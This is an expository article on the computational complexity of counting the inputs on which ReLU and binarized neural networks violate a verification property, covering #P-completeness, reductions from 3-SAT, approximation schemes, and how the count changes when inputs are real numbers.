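# The computational complexity of counting the inputs on which a neural network violates a property

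## What is being counted, and how is the difficulty measured?

A neural network is a function made of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a fixed function to it. In a ReLU network, the type that most of this theory concerns, each hidden neuron outputs max(0, t), where t is its weighted sum. Neural network verification means trying to prove that a network obeys a stated property on every allowed input. A violation is an allowed input on which the network's output breaks the property.

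Verification tools usually decide whether any violation exists. One can also ask how many violations there are, or what share of the allowed inputs they make up. Claiming that a network fails on fewer than one input in a million requires this kind of information. Computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by how fast the time to solve them grows with the size of the instance, ranks deciding and counting far apart in difficulty.

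### The yes-or-no question

An instance of the verification problem consists of a network N, a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) takes Q to be the negation of the desired property, so the question is whether some input x satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)). Its running example is a small ReLU network with two inputs and one output. P says that both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The desired property is that the output is at least 0, so Q says that the output is below 0. On the input (1, 0), the hidden neurons compute the weighted sums 5 and −1, ReLU turns these into 5 and 0, and the output is −5, which violates the property. One violation is enough to make the answer SAT, short for "satisfiable". The answer is UNSAT if no violation exists. A complete verifier is a program that always returns the correct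 answer, given enough time.

### The counting question

The counting problem has two published forms. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, proved their hardness result for binarized neural networks, whose weights are +1 or −1 and whose activations take only two values. They combine the network and the property into one logical specification φ over inputs and outputs, and define neural quantitative verification as counting the assignments that make φ true. Because the inputs determine the outputs, this is the number of inputs that satisfy φ. If φ describes a violation of the property, the count is the number of inputs that violate it.

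A specification may also involve several networks at once, for example to count the inputs on which two networks disagree. Another specification can be used to count the adversarial examples near a given image, which are the inputs that differ from it in at most k bits and receive a different label.

Marzari and colleagues wanted a count for general networks, without first converting them to binarized ones, because the conversion does not in general preserve the violations. Their problem, #DNN-Verification, takes the same triple as the yes-or-no version and returns the number of inputs x that satisfy P(x) and Q(N(x)). With real-valued inputs that number would typically be either zero or infinite, so they assume a grid of finitely many inputs, on the grounds that a machine stores only finitely many digits anyway. They then divide by the number of allowed inputs to get the violation rate:

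$$\mathrm{VR} = \frac{|\{x : P(x) \wedge Q(N(x))\}|}{|\{x : P(x)\}|}$$

For the small network above, a grid with steps of 0.01 has 101 values per input and so 10,201 points. The network violates the property at 8,951 of these points, or 87.7%. For real-valued inputs, the violation rate is a ratio of volumes.

The violation rate is the probability that an allowed input drawn uniformly at random violates the property. Baluta and colleagues interpret their count this way after dividing it by 2ⁿ for n-bit inputs. The rate equals the probability of failure in use only if the inputs that occur in use are spread evenly over the allowed set. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, address the more general problem of finding a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output when inputs follow a given probability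 distribution.

Baluta and colleagues argue for counting violations because training is a random process, so some bad inputs are to be expected, and because the people who build these systems tend to claim good behaviour with high probability anyway. Marzari and colleagues give a practical example from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose 45 networks are a standard verification benchmark. One of its properties concerns an intruding aircraft that is distant and much slower than one's own, and 34 of the 45 networks violate it. A yes-or-no verifier returns the same answer for all 34. For one of them, Marzari and colleagues obtained a lower bound of 2.35% on the violation rate, which means at least 23,547 violations on a grid of three decimal digits, whereas an ordinary verifier would have returned a single counterexample.

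They also suggest using such numbers to pick the safest of several networks. That is reasonable in principle, but their own figures are too coarse for it. The highest lower bound among the 34 networks is 2.35% and the lowest upper bound is 2.50%, so all the intervals overlap and no network can be shown to be safer than another. It therefore matters how precise a count can be and how much computation that takes.

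### P, NP and completeness

A problem belongs to the class P if some algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the instance's length. Checking whether one input violates the property is in P, because it only requires running the network, which takes about one multiplication per weight, and looking at the output. But checking every input this way would take about 10³⁰ runs for a network with 100 input bits.

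NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short witness that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The textbook chapter *#P-completeness* gives the example of a Hamilton cycle, a closed tour of a graph that visits every vertex exactly once. Such a tour may be hard to find, but it is easy to check. For a network whose inputs are bits, the witness is the violating input. For rational inputs, *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) describes a more convenient witness, a list of which ReLU neurons are active and which output 0. Once this list is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find a violating input consistent with the list, or rule one out, in polynomial time. coNP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has such a short witness. "Does the property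 hold on every allowed input?" is a coNP question.

To compare problems, complexity theorists use reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation of instances of A into instances of B with the same answer, so that a fast algorithm for B would give a fast algorithm for A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also lies in NP itself. The original example concerns Boolean formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which are ANDs of ORs, such as

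$$(x_1 \vee x_2) \wedge (\neg x_1 \vee x_2 \vee x_3).$$

Each bracketed part of a CNF formula is a clause. The satisfiability problem, SAT, is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. Cook proved that SAT is NP-complete.

Network verification with linear conditions on inputs and outputs is also NP-complete, and Alsmann, Sälzer and Lange show that it remains so for networks whose weights come from a fixed-precision arithmetic. They credit the proof for the rational case to a 2021 paper by Sälzer and Lange, and write that earlier papers, starting with one by Katz and co-workers in 2017, had only claimed the result. NP-completeness is strong evidence that a problem is hard, but not proof, since nobody has shown that P and NP differ. It also concerns the worst case, so particular networks may be easy to verify.

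### Counting classes

*The Complexity of Computing the Permanent* (Valiant, 1979) introduced the class #P, pronounced "sharp P". Solving an NP problem means deciding whether a witness exists, while solving the matching #P problem means counting the witnesses. The counting version of SAT is #SAT. The formula above has three variables and so eight assignments. Five of them make it true, so the answer to #SAT is 5.

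A counting problem is #P-complete if it is in #P and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in #P. #SAT is #P-complete. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because the count shows whether there are any solutions. Arora and Barak (2007) point out in *Computational Complexity* that nobody knows whether exact counting would also be easy if P = NP.

The class PP expresses the difficulty of counting through yes-or-no questions. A PP question asks whether at least half of all candidates are solutions, for example whether a network's violation rate is at least 50%. One extra input bit converts the question of whether at least k of 2ⁿ inputs are violations into this form. When the bit is 0, the solutions are the original violations. When it is 1, exactly 2ⁿ − k of the inputs count as solutions, whether or not they are violations. At least half of the 2ⁿ⁺¹ new candidates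 are then solutions exactly when the original count is at least k. About n such questions, each halving the range of possible counts, determine the exact number. This is why, as Arora and Barak state, PP equals P exactly when all of #P is computable in polynomial time.

Random sampling does not settle PP questions in general, but it does work for BPP, the class of questions that a coin-tossing algorithm can answer in polynomial time with error probability at most 1/3 on every instance. Suppose a network's violation rate is guaranteed to be either at most 1/3 or at least 2/3. Running the network on one random input then gives the right verdict with probability at least 2/3, and a majority vote over many random inputs makes an error as unlikely as one likes. Without the guarantee, a network with 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs might violate the property on exactly half of them or on one fewer than half,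 and no feasible sample is large enough to distinguish these cases.

RP is stricter than BPP because the algorithm may err in only one direction. On a "no" instance it always answers no, and on a "yes" instance it answers yes with probability at least 1/2. For example, if a network is guaranteed to have either no violations or violations on at least half its inputs, testing 20 random inputs is enough to tell which. Finding a violation proves that the network has them, and if it does, the chance of missing them all is below one in a million. If NP = RP, then every NP-complete problem has an algorithm with this one-sided error. Few researchers believe this, so hardness theorems about approximate counting often carry the condition "unless NP = RP".

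### Oracles and the polynomial hierarchy

An oracle is an imagined subroutine that answers any question of a given type in a single step. It is used to study which other problems would become easy if a given problem were easy. An NP oracle answers NP questions, and a complete verifier serves as one for networks if its running time is ignored. With such an oracle, one can find a violation as well as detect that one exists. One first asks whether there is any violation, and if there is, whether there is one whose first input bit is 0. If so, one fixes that bit to 0, otherwise to 1, and then repeats the step for each remaining bit. For an input of n bits, this finds a complete violating input after n + 1 questions. The same method does not count the violations, because each answer shows only whether a region contains a violation, not how many it contains.

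The polynomial hierarchy extends NP by allowing more quantifiers. An NP question has the form "does there exist a w such that ...", followed by something easy to check. Questions one level up have the form "does there exist a w such that for all v ...", and each further level adds another quantifier, alternating between "there exists" and "for all". Backdoor detection is an example of a second-level question. It asks whether there exists a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels, such that for all values of the rest of the input, the network gives the attacker's chosen output. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that detecting such triggers in ReLU networks is complete for the second level when the trigger's entries come from a finite alphabet. Certifying robustness is one level lower. A polynomial number of robustness checks therefore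 cannot replace backdoor detection unless the hierarchy collapses to fewer levels, which most complexity theorists do not expect. Toda proved that exact counting is at least as powerful as the entire hierarchy.

Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, found one family of networks on which several of these classes appear. These ReLU networks have three neurons per hidden layer and take a single number between 0 and 1 as input. An allowed input has n digits in base 4, each of them 1 or 3, which encode the truth values of n Boolean variables, so there are 2ⁿ allowed inputs. The table lists what Bournez and colleagues proved about these inputs.

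| Question about the allowed inputs | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is the output 0 on at least one? | NP-complete |
| Is the output 0 on all of them? | coNP-complete |
| On how many is the output 0? | #P-complete |
| Is the output 0 on more than half? | PP-complete |

The networks and the inputs are of the same type in every row. Only the question changes.

### Two kinds of reduction between counting problems

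A reduction between yes-or-no problems has to preserve the answer. For counting problems, one of the two common conventions described by Trevisan (2014) in *Notes for Lecture 6* is the parsimonious reduction, which translates each instance into one with exactly the same number of solutions. His example turns a Boolean circuit into a CNF formula by adding, for each gate, one new variable and at most four clauses that force the variable to equal the gate's output. The circuit's inputs determine all the gate values, so each input that makes the circuit output 1 corresponds to exactly one satisfying assignment.

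A general counting reduction, also called an oracle or Turing reduction, is looser. It may call an oracle for the target problem many times and do arithmetic on the results. Valiant defined #P-completeness using these reductions, so a counting problem can be #P-complete even when the corresponding yes-or-no problem is easy. One of his examples is counting the assignments that make a CNF formula false. Finding one such assignment is trivial, since falsifying a single clause is enough, but counting them all is #P-complete because subtracting their number from 2ⁿ, where n is the number of variables, gives the answer to #SAT. The formula above has 3 falsifying assignments out of 8, which leaves 8 − 3 = 5 satisfying ones. The negation of a CNF formula is an OR of ANDs, known as disjunctive normal form (DNF), so #SAT for DNF formulas is also #P-complete.

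Whether a reduction preserves the count or requires a subtraction to recover it matters a great deal when counts are estimated. Suppose a formula with 100 variables has exactly one satisfying assignment. Then 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 assignments falsify it. If we know that number only to within 1%, we can't subtract it from 2¹⁰⁰ to find out whether the formula has zero, one or a billion satisfying assignments. A parsimonious reduction preserves the count, so an estimate for the translated instance is an equally good estimate for the original, and hardness of approximation carries over along with hardness of exact counting. Baluta and colleagues use a parsimonious reduction from CNF counting to prove their problem #P-hard. Marzari and colleagues use a one-to-one match between satisfying assignments and violations to prove theirs #P-complete.

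### What counts as a good estimate

An estimate has additive error ε if it differs from the true value by at most ε. It has multiplicative error ε if it is within a factor 1 + ε of the true value. Baluta and colleagues adopt the multiplicative form in their definition of approximate verification. For a true count c, the procedure has to return a number r with

$$\frac{c}{1+\varepsilon} \le r \le (1+\varepsilon)\,c$$

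with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses both ε and δ.

Additive guarantees require few samples. The method is to run the network on random inputs and report the fraction that violate the property. By a standard bound, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples suffice for an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, regardless of the size of the network or the number of possible inputs. An error of 5 percentage points at 99.9% confidence takes 1,521 samples. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a guarantee with the same error and confidence for networks with internal memory. Part of the error allowance goes to a learned classifier that the method depends on, which leaves 2 points each for checking the classifier and for sampling. This raises the total to only about 20,000 queries.

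If a network's true violation rate is one in a billion, an estimate of 0 has an additive error of only one in a billion, which would satisfy almost any additive standard. Its multiplicative error is unbounded, because no factor turns 0 into a positive number. If the network has 64 input bits, the estimate misses about 18 billion violations. Sampling would almost certainly produce this estimate, because the chance that 1,521 random inputs include even one violation is about 1.5 in a million. An estimate of two in a billion has the same additive error but is off by only a factor of 2. A multiplicative estimator also has to solve the yes-or-no problem of whether any violation exists, because when there are none, the only estimate within any factor of the truth is 0.

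The usual standard for efficient estimation is the fully polynomial randomized approximation scheme (FPRAS). The textbook chapter *Sampling and counting* defines this as a randomized algorithm that comes within a factor e^ε of the true count (nearly 1 + ε when ε is small) with probability at least 3/4, in time polynomial in the instance's length and 1/ε. The figure 3/4 is arbitrary, because repeated runs can raise it with little extra computation. Increasing precision takes more computation, since each further correct digit makes 1/ε ten times larger and multiplies the permitted running time by some fixed power of ten. An FPTAS gives the same guarantee without randomness, so its answer is always within the factor. Deterministic schemes of this sort also have other names, such as FPASC in *Approximate Counting*.

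#P-completeness does not by itself exclude an FPRAS. Think of workers and jobs, with a list of who can do what, and count the ways to give every worker exactly one job so that no job is left over. Valiant's 1979 theorem makes this count #P-complete, and yet, as Arora and Barak report, an FPRAS for it exists. For binarized networks the situation is worse: Baluta and colleagues note that their parsimonious reduction rules out any FPRAS for the number of violations unless NP = RP.

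## Why is counting violations harder than finding one?

The usual proof that network verification is NP-hard translates a logical formula into a network so that the inputs that violate the property are exactly the assignments that make the formula true. Katz, Barrett and colleagues published this translation in *Reluplex* (2017), along with a verification algorithm for ReLU networks. They start from 3-SAT, the NP-complete version of SAT in which every clause has three literals (variables or their negations). They only needed the translation to preserve whether a solution exists, but it also preserves the number of solutions, which makes counting violations #P-complete.

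### Turning a formula into a network

We assume for now that each input of the network is either 0 (false) or 1 (true). Katz and colleagues build the network from three components, which they call gadgets.

The negation gadget computes 1 − x, which swaps 0 and 1.

The disjunction gadget computes the truth value of a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃:

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3))$$

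If all three literals are 0, the ReLU neuron outputs 1 and y is 0. If one or more literals are 1, the neuron's weighted sum is zero or negative, so it outputs 0 and y is 1.

The conjunction gadget adds up the y values of all n clauses. Each value is 0 or 1, so the total is n if every clause is true and smaller otherwise.

Suppose the desired property is that the output is less than n. An input violates this property exactly when the corresponding assignment makes the whole formula true, so a fast complete verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The property is artificial, but it shows that network verification contains 3-SAT as a special case.

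### A small example, worked out in full

Take the formula

$$(x_1 \vee x_2) \wedge (\neg x_1 \vee x_3).$$

Its clauses have two literals each, which makes no difference to the gadgets. (To get three, one can write a literal twice. The clause's neuron then sees a larger sum when that literal is true, and still outputs 0.) For the first clause, the ReLU neuron computes max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). In the second clause, the negated literal is 1 − x₁, so the neuron's weighted sum is 1 − (1 − x₁) − x₃, which simplifies to x₁ − x₃. The negation needs no neuron of its own, because it only changes a sign and a constant. The whole network is

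$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 1 - x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_3), \qquad y = 2 - h_1 - h_2.$$

Each hidden neuron outputs 1 if its clause is false and 0 if it is true, so y is 2 minus the number of false clauses. These are the values on all eight inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | h₁ | h₂ | y | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | false |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | false |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | true |
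| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | true |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | false |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | true |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | false |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | true |

The output equals 2 on four inputs, and these are the four satisfying assignments. The violation rate is 50%.

The network needs the ReLU so that a clause counts the same whether one or all of its literals are true. Without it, the network could only add up the true literals, which gives (x₁ + x₂) + (1 − x₁ + x₃) = 1 + x₂ + x₃. This sum also equals 2 on four inputs, but the matching count is a coincidence, because two of those inputs don't satisfy the formula. On (0, 0, 1), for example, the first clause has no true literals, but the second has two, so the sum is still 2. On (1, 1, 1), the formula is true, but the sum is 3.

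Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, draw the network for a larger formula with four variables and three clauses. With shorter names for the variables and one repeated literal left out, it is

$$(a \vee b) \wedge (b \vee \neg a \vee \neg c) \wedge (c \vee d \vee \neg b).$$

Here the output has to reach 3. If b is true, the first two clauses hold, and the third holds only if c or d is true, which leaves 6 assignments. If b is false, a has to be true and c false, but d can take either value, which adds 2 more. The network therefore has 8 violations among its 16 inputs.

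### The two halves of #P-completeness

In both examples, the network's only inputs are the formula's variables. Each assignment therefore corresponds to exactly one input vector, and the output reaches n exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. Marzari and colleagues use this one-to-one match. It depends on restricting the inputs to 0 and 1, since fractional inputs can also bring the output to n.

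Marzari and colleagues write out only the reduction, which proves hardness. The proof that the problem is also in #P is short but involves one detail about the size of numbers.

A function g is in #P if, for each instance x, g(x) is the number of strings y, of length a fixed polynomial in the length of x, for which x and y together pass a polynomial-time check (notation from the theory blog Computational Complexity, 2020). Here x describes the network and the property, and y is a candidate input written in bits. The check tests whether the input is allowed, runs the network on it and tests whether the output violates the property.

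Checking one input takes polynomial time because running the network takes few operations and the numbers stay short enough for each operation to be fast. Suppose the weights are fractions, and write all the values in a layer over a common denominator. Each layer then lengthens the numerators and denominators by roughly as many digits as its weights and biases contain in total, so the numbers at the output are about as long as the description of the whole network. The same argument works for a finer grid, such as inputs with three decimal digits, because each point on it also has a short description.

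The other half starts with any function g in #P and any instance x. The check for g runs in polynomial time, so a Boolean circuit of polynomial size can perform it, with the bits of y as inputs. This circuit outputs 1 on exactly g(x) inputs. The translation in Trevisan's example, which goes back to the mathematician Grigori Tseitin, then adds one variable per gate and produces a CNF formula with exactly g(x) satisfying assignments and at most three literals per clause. The gadgets turn this formula into a network with exactly g(x) violations. Each step takes polynomial time, so a fast program for counting violations could be used to compute every function in #P quickly.

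Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, skip the formula and build the network directly from the circuit. A NOT gate becomes max(0, 1 − x). An AND gate with m inputs becomes

$$\max(0,\ x_1 + \dots + x_m - (m-1)),$$

which is 1 if all the inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. An OR gate is a combination of NOT and AND gates. If a gate needs a value from several layers back, a chain of neurons that each compute max(0, x) passes the value along unchanged. Wherever the circuit has no wire, the network has a weight of 0. The finished network computes the same function as the circuit on the same inputs, so the count stays the same without any extra variables to keep track of.

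### The reduction for binarized networks

Every weight in a binarized network is +1 or −1, never 0, so Baluta and colleagues needed another construction for their hardness theorem. They represent true as 1 and false as −1, use one neuron per clause, and add a final neuron that computes the AND of the clauses.

The neuron for a clause with m literals gives weight +1 to each plain variable and −1 to each negated one, so every true literal adds 1 to the sum and every false literal subtracts 1. The sum is −m if all the literals are false and at least 2 − m otherwise. The neuron should output −1 in the first case and 1 in the second. The final neuron adds the n clause outputs and outputs 1 if the total is at least n, which requires every clause output to be 1.

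The construction as printed has a slip in the clause neuron. Baluta and colleagues add a constant m to the sum and have the neuron output 1 when the result is at least 0. If every literal is false, the result is −m + m = 0, so the neuron still outputs 1, and the network accepts every input. Adding m − 1 instead fixes this, because the result is then −1 if all the literals are false and at least 1 otherwise.

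The treatment of variables that do not occur in a clause needs more repair. In the ReLU network above, x₃ has weight 0 in h₁, so it has no effect there. Baluta and colleagues instead give each clause its own set of inputs, one for each literal, so a formula with n clauses of m literals becomes a network with m·n inputs. The running example then has four inputs, including a separate copy of x₁ for each clause, and the two copies can take different values. Each clause is true for 3 of the 4 settings of its own inputs, so the network accepts 3 × 3 = 9 of its 16 inputs, although the formula has only 4 satisfying assignments. The contradiction (x₁) ∧ (¬x₁) has no satisfying assignment, but its network accepts one input, on which the two copies of x₁ differ.

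The property can restrict the inputs as well as the outputs, so it can add the requirement missing from the network, that all copies of a variable be equal. In the example, 8 of the 16 inputs meet this requirement, and the network accepts 4 of those.

This still assumes that a clause's neuron has no connection, or equivalently a weight of 0, to the inputs of other clauses. If every neuron must have a nonzero weight on every input, the unwanted variables can be made to cancel out. Each variable gets exactly two inputs, which the property requires to be equal. If a clause does not contain the variable, its neuron gives one input weight +1 and the other −1, so their contributions add up to 0. If the clause does contain it, both weights have the same sign and the contribution doubles. The sum is then −2m if all the literals are false and at least 4 − 2m otherwise, so a constant of 2m − 1 separates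 the two cases. The running example now has six inputs. Of the 64 settings, 8 satisfy the equalities, and the network accepts 4 of these.

With these repairs, each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one accepted input that the property allows, so the reduction preserves the count. The theorem of Baluta and colleagues is therefore correct, and so is its consequence that no FPRAS exists unless NP = RP, which depends on the reduction preserving the count.

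### Why NP-completeness does not settle the count

Marzari and colleagues point out that counting violations is not necessarily #P-complete just because deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. An NP-hardness proof only has to preserve the yes-or-no answer, so it may turn a problem with one solution into a problem with a thousand.

The usual translation from SAT to 3-SAT does change the count. To shorten a clause with four literals, it introduces a new variable w and splits the clause in two:

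$$(a \vee b \vee c \vee d) \quad\longrightarrow\quad (a \vee b \vee w) \wedge (\neg w \vee c \vee d).$$

The long clause is true for 15 of the 16 settings of a, b, c and d, but the two short clauses have 24 solutions. In 9 of the 15 settings, each short clause already contains a true literal without w, so w can be either true or false and the setting counts twice. In the other 6, w has only one possible value. Because some settings count twice and others once, dividing the total by a fixed number does not recover the original count. The double counting does not affect the yes-or-no question of whether a solution exists.

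The count is easy to correct in this example. Adding the clauses (¬a ∨ ¬w) and (¬b ∨ ¬w) allows w to be true only if a and b are both false. Then w has exactly one possible value in each of the 15 cases, so the count is 15 again.

Other reductions are harder to repair. The 3-colouring problem is to give each vertex of a graph one of three colours so that neighbouring vertices differ. A later post on the same blog, Computational Complexity (2022), recounts how two theorists looked for a proof that counting these colourings is #P-complete. The standard NP-completeness proof does not show this, although a paper they had seen claimed that it does. One of them found a way to represent the OR of two variables with a unique colouring, but the proof needs an OR of three. They eventually found an unpublished paper with a proof that starts from a different version of 3-SAT.

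The same post asks whether every natural NP-complete problem has a #P-complete counting version, and answers "surely yes", though it adds that nobody can make "natural" precise. So if a natural problem is NP-complete, its counting version is very likely #P-complete, but this still has to be proved. To prove it, somebody has to find a reduction for each problem that preserves the count or allows it to be recovered.

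The difficulty also depends on what one counts. For the networks built from 3-SAT formulas, counting the violating inputs is #P-complete, but counting the different activation patterns among them is no harder than deciding whether a violation exists. An activation pattern is the list of which neurons are active. The output of these networks reaches n only if every hidden ReLU neuron outputs 0, so all violations share the same pattern. The number of patterns is therefore 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it is not. The running example has 4 violations and 1 pattern.

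Livne (2009), in *A note on #P-completeness of NP-witnessing relations*, treats #P-completeness as a feature of the relation between instances and their witnesses. He studies when a yes-or-no problem, even an easy one, can have a witness relation for which counting the witnesses is #P-complete.

### A single threshold neuron

One neuron is enough to provide an easy yes-or-no problem of this kind. A threshold neuron with weights w₁, ..., wₙ and threshold T outputs 1, or fires, when

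$$w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n \ge T.$$

Suppose a neuron takes inputs of 0 or 1 and fires when their weighted sum is at least T, and that firing is the violation. Setting every input with a positive weight to 1 and all the others to 0 gives the largest sum the neuron can reach. If that sum is below T, the neuron never fires. Otherwise, we have found a violation. This check takes one pass through the weights, and Barceló and colleagues show that it also works when some of the inputs have fixed values.

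Counting the inputs on which the neuron fires is nevertheless #P-complete. Barceló and colleagues prove this with two problems about sets of whole numbers. #Knapsack asks how many subsets of the numbers s₁, ..., sₙ have a sum of at most k. #SubsetSum asks how many have a sum of exactly k, and they cite earlier work for its #P-completeness. The two are related by a subtraction, because the subsets with sum exactly k are those with sum at most k, minus those with sum at most k − 1. A neuron with weights s₁, ..., sₙ and threshold k + 1 fires on precisely the subsets that #Knapsack leaves out, so subtracting its count from 2ⁿ gives the answer to #Knapsack. Combining these steps gives

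$$\#\{\text{subsets with sum } k\} = F(k) - F(k+1),$$

where F(T) is the number of inputs on which the neuron with threshold T fires.

A problem about adding up a few numbers can be as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, because a standard trick writes the formula into the numbers' digits. Eight five-digit numbers are enough for the running example, (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃). Each number has one digit for each of the three variables, followed by one for each of the two clauses.

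| Number | What choosing it means |
|---|---|
| 10010 | x₁ is true, which helps clause 1 |
| 10001 | x₁ is false, which helps clause 2 |
| 01010 | x₂ is true, which helps clause 1 |
| 01000 | x₂ is false |
| 00101 | x₃ is true, which helps clause 2 |
| 00100 | x₃ is false |
| 00010 | filler for clause 1 |
| 00001 | filler for clause 2 |

The target sum is 11122. No digit position can add up to more than 3, so nothing carries over and each position works independently. The three 1s in the target mean that a subset has to contain exactly one of the two numbers for each variable, and so it describes an assignment. Each 2 belongs to a clause. If the clause has two true literals, they already add up to 2, and the subset must leave out the filler. If it has one true literal, the subset must include the filler. If it has none, the filler contributes only 1 and the sum falls short. Each satisfying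 assignment therefore corresponds to exactly one subset with the target sum. (A clause with three literals needs two fillers, worth 1 and 2 in its position, and a target digit of 4.)

We can use the eight numbers as the weights of a threshold neuron, which has 256 possible inputs. With a threshold of 11,122 the neuron fires on 121 of them, and with a threshold of 11,123 it fires on 117. The difference is 4, the number of satisfying assignments of the formula. One pass through the weights shows that the neuron can fire at either threshold, but we need the exact counts to learn anything about the formula.

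The subtraction is unavoidable unless P = NP. A parsimonious reduction from #SAT to this problem would translate an unsatisfiable formula into a neuron that never fires, and a satisfiable formula into one that sometimes does. Since we can tell these apart in linear time, we could then solve SAT in polynomial time. Some definitions of #P-completeness accept only parsimonious reductions, as in *The Complexity of Finding Reset Words in Finite Automata* (2010). Under such a definition, the problem for one neuron could be #P-complete only if P = NP. Valiant's definition allows the subtraction. Under either definition, a fast exact algorithm for one neuron would let us solve every problem in #P quickly. The subtraction does limit what the proof shows about estimating the count, and we can in fact approximate the count efficiently for one neuron.

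The proof also relies on long weights, which in the construction above have one digit for every variable and every clause. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses therefore gives weights of up to 500 digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, only a few different sums can occur, and Barceló and colleagues show that exact counting takes polynomial time. For ReLU networks with several layers, counting remains #P-complete even with small weights, as in the networks built from 3-SAT formulas, whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1.

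Barceló and colleagues studied how hard it is to explain a classifier's decisions, comparing a single threshold neuron with ReLU networks on several questions. In their setting, the inputs are bits and the output is 0 or 1.

| Question | One threshold neuron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k input bits change the output? | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these fixed bits determine the output, whatever the other bits are? | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
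| Do some k or fewer bits of this input determine the output? | polynomial time | complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| With these bits fixed, on how many inputs is the output 1? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The yes-or-no questions are easy for a single neuron and hard for a network, but the counting question is in the same complexity class for both. The difficulty of counting therefore can't come only from the difficulty of finding a violation, because finding one is trivial for a single neuron.

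For one neuron, a program can find all the violations one after another, with little work between them. It fixes the input bits one at a time and checks after each choice, in linear time, whether the neuron can still fire. If the neuron can't fire, the program abandons that branch and tries the other value. The program would list the 121 violations of the eight-input neuron almost instantly. But if a neuron has 100 input bits and fires on half of the possible inputs, the list has more than 6 × 10²⁹ entries. An efficient counting method has to compute the number of violations without listing them.

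## What changes when inputs are real numbers?

The match between satisfying assignments and violations depends on inputs being 0 or 1. Most networks take real numbers, such as speeds or pixel brightnesses. If each input can be any number between 0 and 1, the networks built from 3-SAT formulas have violations that don't correspond to any assignment.

### Violations between the corners

A clause's neuron outputs 0 when its literals add up to at least 1. If every input is 1/2, then every literal is also 1/2, negated or not, and the three in each clause add up to 3/2. All n clauses therefore count as true and the output reaches n, so this input is a violation for every 3-SAT formula, satisfiable or not.

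In the appendix with their #P-completeness proof, Marzari and colleagues write that any input on which the output reaches n must consist of 0s and 1s. This is true only because they restrict the inputs to 0 and 1 earlier in the proof, "for simplicity". They add that a finer grid could replace the restriction, but the one-to-one match then fails.

The mismatch can be large. For example, the formula made of all eight clauses that contain each of three variables once, negated or not, is unsatisfiable because every assignment falsifies exactly one clause. But an input violates the property whenever the distances from its three coordinates to the nearer of 0 and 1 add up to at least 1, and such inputs fill 1/6 of the cube.

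*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives a two-variable example of the same problem. The printed formula, (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂), is in fact satisfied when x₁ is false and x₂ is true. Adding the clause (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) makes it unsatisfiable, but the network for the four clauses still has one violation, at (1/2, 1/2).

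The fractional violations also make the yes-or-no question easy. The output reaches n exactly when every clause neuron's weighted sum is at most 0, and each of these conditions is a linear inequality. The violations therefore form a polytope, a convex region with flat sides, and linear programming can find a point in it, or show that it is empty, in polynomial time. So these gadgets alone don't prove that verification is NP-hard on the whole cube.

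### The violation rate depends on the grid

In the running example, (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃), an input is a violation when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₃ ≥ x₁. When each variable is 0 or 1, 4 of the 8 possible inputs are violations.

If each xᵢ can also be 1/2, there are 27 inputs. When x₁ is 0, x₂ has to be 1 and x₃ can be anything, which gives 3 violations. When x₁ is 1/2, x₂ and x₃ can each be 1/2 or 1, which gives 4. When x₁ is 1, x₂ can be anything and x₃ has to be 1, which gives 3 more. The violation rate is 10/27, or about 37%.

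On the whole cube, the rate is a volume. For a fixed x₁, a share x₁ of the possible values of x₂ is large enough, and so is a share 1 − x₁ of the values of x₃. The volume is therefore

$$\int_0^1 x_1(1-x_1)\,dx_1 = \frac{1}{6}.$$

If we write z for 1 − x₂, the two conditions become z ≤ x₁ ≤ x₃. Three random numbers are equally likely to come in any of six orders, and only this order is a violation, which gives the 1/6.

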